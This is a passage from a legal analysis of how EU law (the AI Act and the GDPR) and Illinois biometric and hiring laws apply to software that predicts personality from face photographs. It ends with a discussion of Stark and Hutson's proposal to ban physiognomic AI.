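It is less clear whether the Act's emotion provisions cover personality prediction. The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Its examples, such as happiness, anger and shame, are passing states, whereas a trait is a lasting tendency, which suggests that traits fall outside the definition. Detecting a smile doesn't count either, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. But the Commission wants a broad reading and warns against using the word "attitude" to get around the rule. A vendor that reports an applicant as "nervous" is inferring an emotion, and a court might not accept that renaming the same output "neuroticism" changes this. Separate Commission guidelines from 2025 apply the workplace ban on emotion recognition to recruitment, so predicting applicants'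 personalities from their photographs could be prohibited if it counts as emotion recognition.

The recruitment provision is much clearer. It covers systems intended to evaluate candidates, and the European Commission reads "evaluate" to include any scoring of a person's suitability, merit or potential. The score must appreciably influence the decision but need not determine it. The Commission's examples include tools that search social media and professional sites for candidates, and tools that rank applicants partly by their "social and emotional competencies". The provision doesn't depend on biometric data, so it also covers a model that assesses candidates by the background or clothes in a profile picture.

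Annex III exempts systems that do minor tasks, such as sorting documents, unless they profile people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, so it includes personality scoring. A vendor therefore could not claim the exemption by describing its scores as preparation for a human decision. But a tool that an applicant uses privately to choose the most conscientious-looking of ten photographs would probably fall outside the provision, because the Commission excludes tools that only help candidates improve their own applications.

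Since February 2025, Article 5 has also forbidden predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits. In the EU, this would rule out most of what Faception claimed to offer if its predictions were based on the face alone.

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties for systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an old personality tool after December 2027 without the duties ever applying to it.

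When the duties apply, vendors will have to manage risks, document their data, allow for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. A vendor could perhaps comply by declaring a correlation of 0.24, which would at least let an employer calculate the figures in the table at the start of this section. The 2026 regulation also makes testing for bias easier by letting employers as well as vendors process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct discrimination.

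### Data protection law

The Commission stresses that high-risk status doesn't make a system lawful under other rules. The most important is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, which covers advertising and other uses that the AI Act doesn't regulate. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and so is a score computed from it. Anyone who processes either needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. They must also normally tell the person, even if the picture was public. Consent is a doubtful basis in hiring, because an applicant who wants the job is hardly free to refuse.

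Article 9 of the regulation gives biometric data stronger protection only if the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. The first stage of a network like Kachur and colleagues' turns a face into 128 numbers that can distinguish one person from another, so they could be used to identify someone. A company that uses them only to estimate conscientiousness can still argue that Article 9 doesn't apply, because its purpose is different.

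Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Automatically rejecting a job applicant based on a photo score would normally count as such a decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as one if someone else relies heavily on the score. A vendor of personality scores might therefore be responsible even though the employer sends the rejection.

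The clearest enforcement cases about collecting public photographs involve identifying people rather than predicting their personality. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from billions of pictures copied from the web. Italy's data protection authority fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. These cases show that European regulators restrict how companies use photographs, even public ones.

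### Illinois

American law has focused more on recognising people from their faces than on inferring their traits. Tkachenko and Jedidi give two examples from 2019: a federal bill that would have required consent for linking a face to a unique identifier, and a San Francisco ordinance that stopped city departments from using facial recognition. Neither would have covered a program that estimates personality without identifying the person.

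Illinois goes further with its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a "scan of hand or face geometry". People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The act excludes photographs, but courts have allowed claims over face scans made from them. Companies have argued that a scan counts only if it can identify someone. That argument would be weak for a company whose network starts by computing a face-recognition template. In 2024 a federal court in Illinois let job applicants proceed with claims under the act against HireVue over its earlier video analysis.

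Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, regulates employers that use AI to analyse applicants' recorded interviews. They must tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and obtain consent. They must also delete a video within 30 days if the applicant asks. The act would cover a tool like Retorio's, but not one that scores a LinkedIn photograph, because it applies only to videos that applicants submit. A later amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act partly fills this gap. From January 2026, it prohibits employers from using AI in recruitment in ways that discriminate, whether the AI analyses videos, photographs or other data, and requires them to notify applicants that they use it.

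### The proposal for a ban

In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson define physiognomic AI as software that infers or ranks people's character, capabilities, protected status or future prospects from their physical or behavioural characteristics. Software that predicts Big Five scores from face photographs fits this definition. Stark and Hutson argue that notice and consent are not enough for such software.

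Stark and Hutson want lawmakers to abolish such systems. They suggest declaring physiognomic AI unfair and deceptive in itself under consumer protection law, so that regulators wouldn't have to prove case by case that a product misleads or harms people. Lawmakers could also add a ban to biometric privacy laws, which now mostly require consent, and forbid the practice in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels. They doubt that audits and transparency rules can solve the problem, because even a fairer system would still rank people by their faces.

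For hiring, the weak accuracy supports a ban, which would deprive employers of little that they couldn't get from an interview or a work sample. The breadth of the definition is harder to defend. A law would need exceptions for doctors who use software to look for signs of genetic disorders in children's faces, and for researchers who need to build personality models to find out whether such models rely on skin colour or camera angle. The EU avoids this difficulty by regulating particular uses, but its AI Act leaves the same score almost unregulated when an advertiser computes it instead of an employer.
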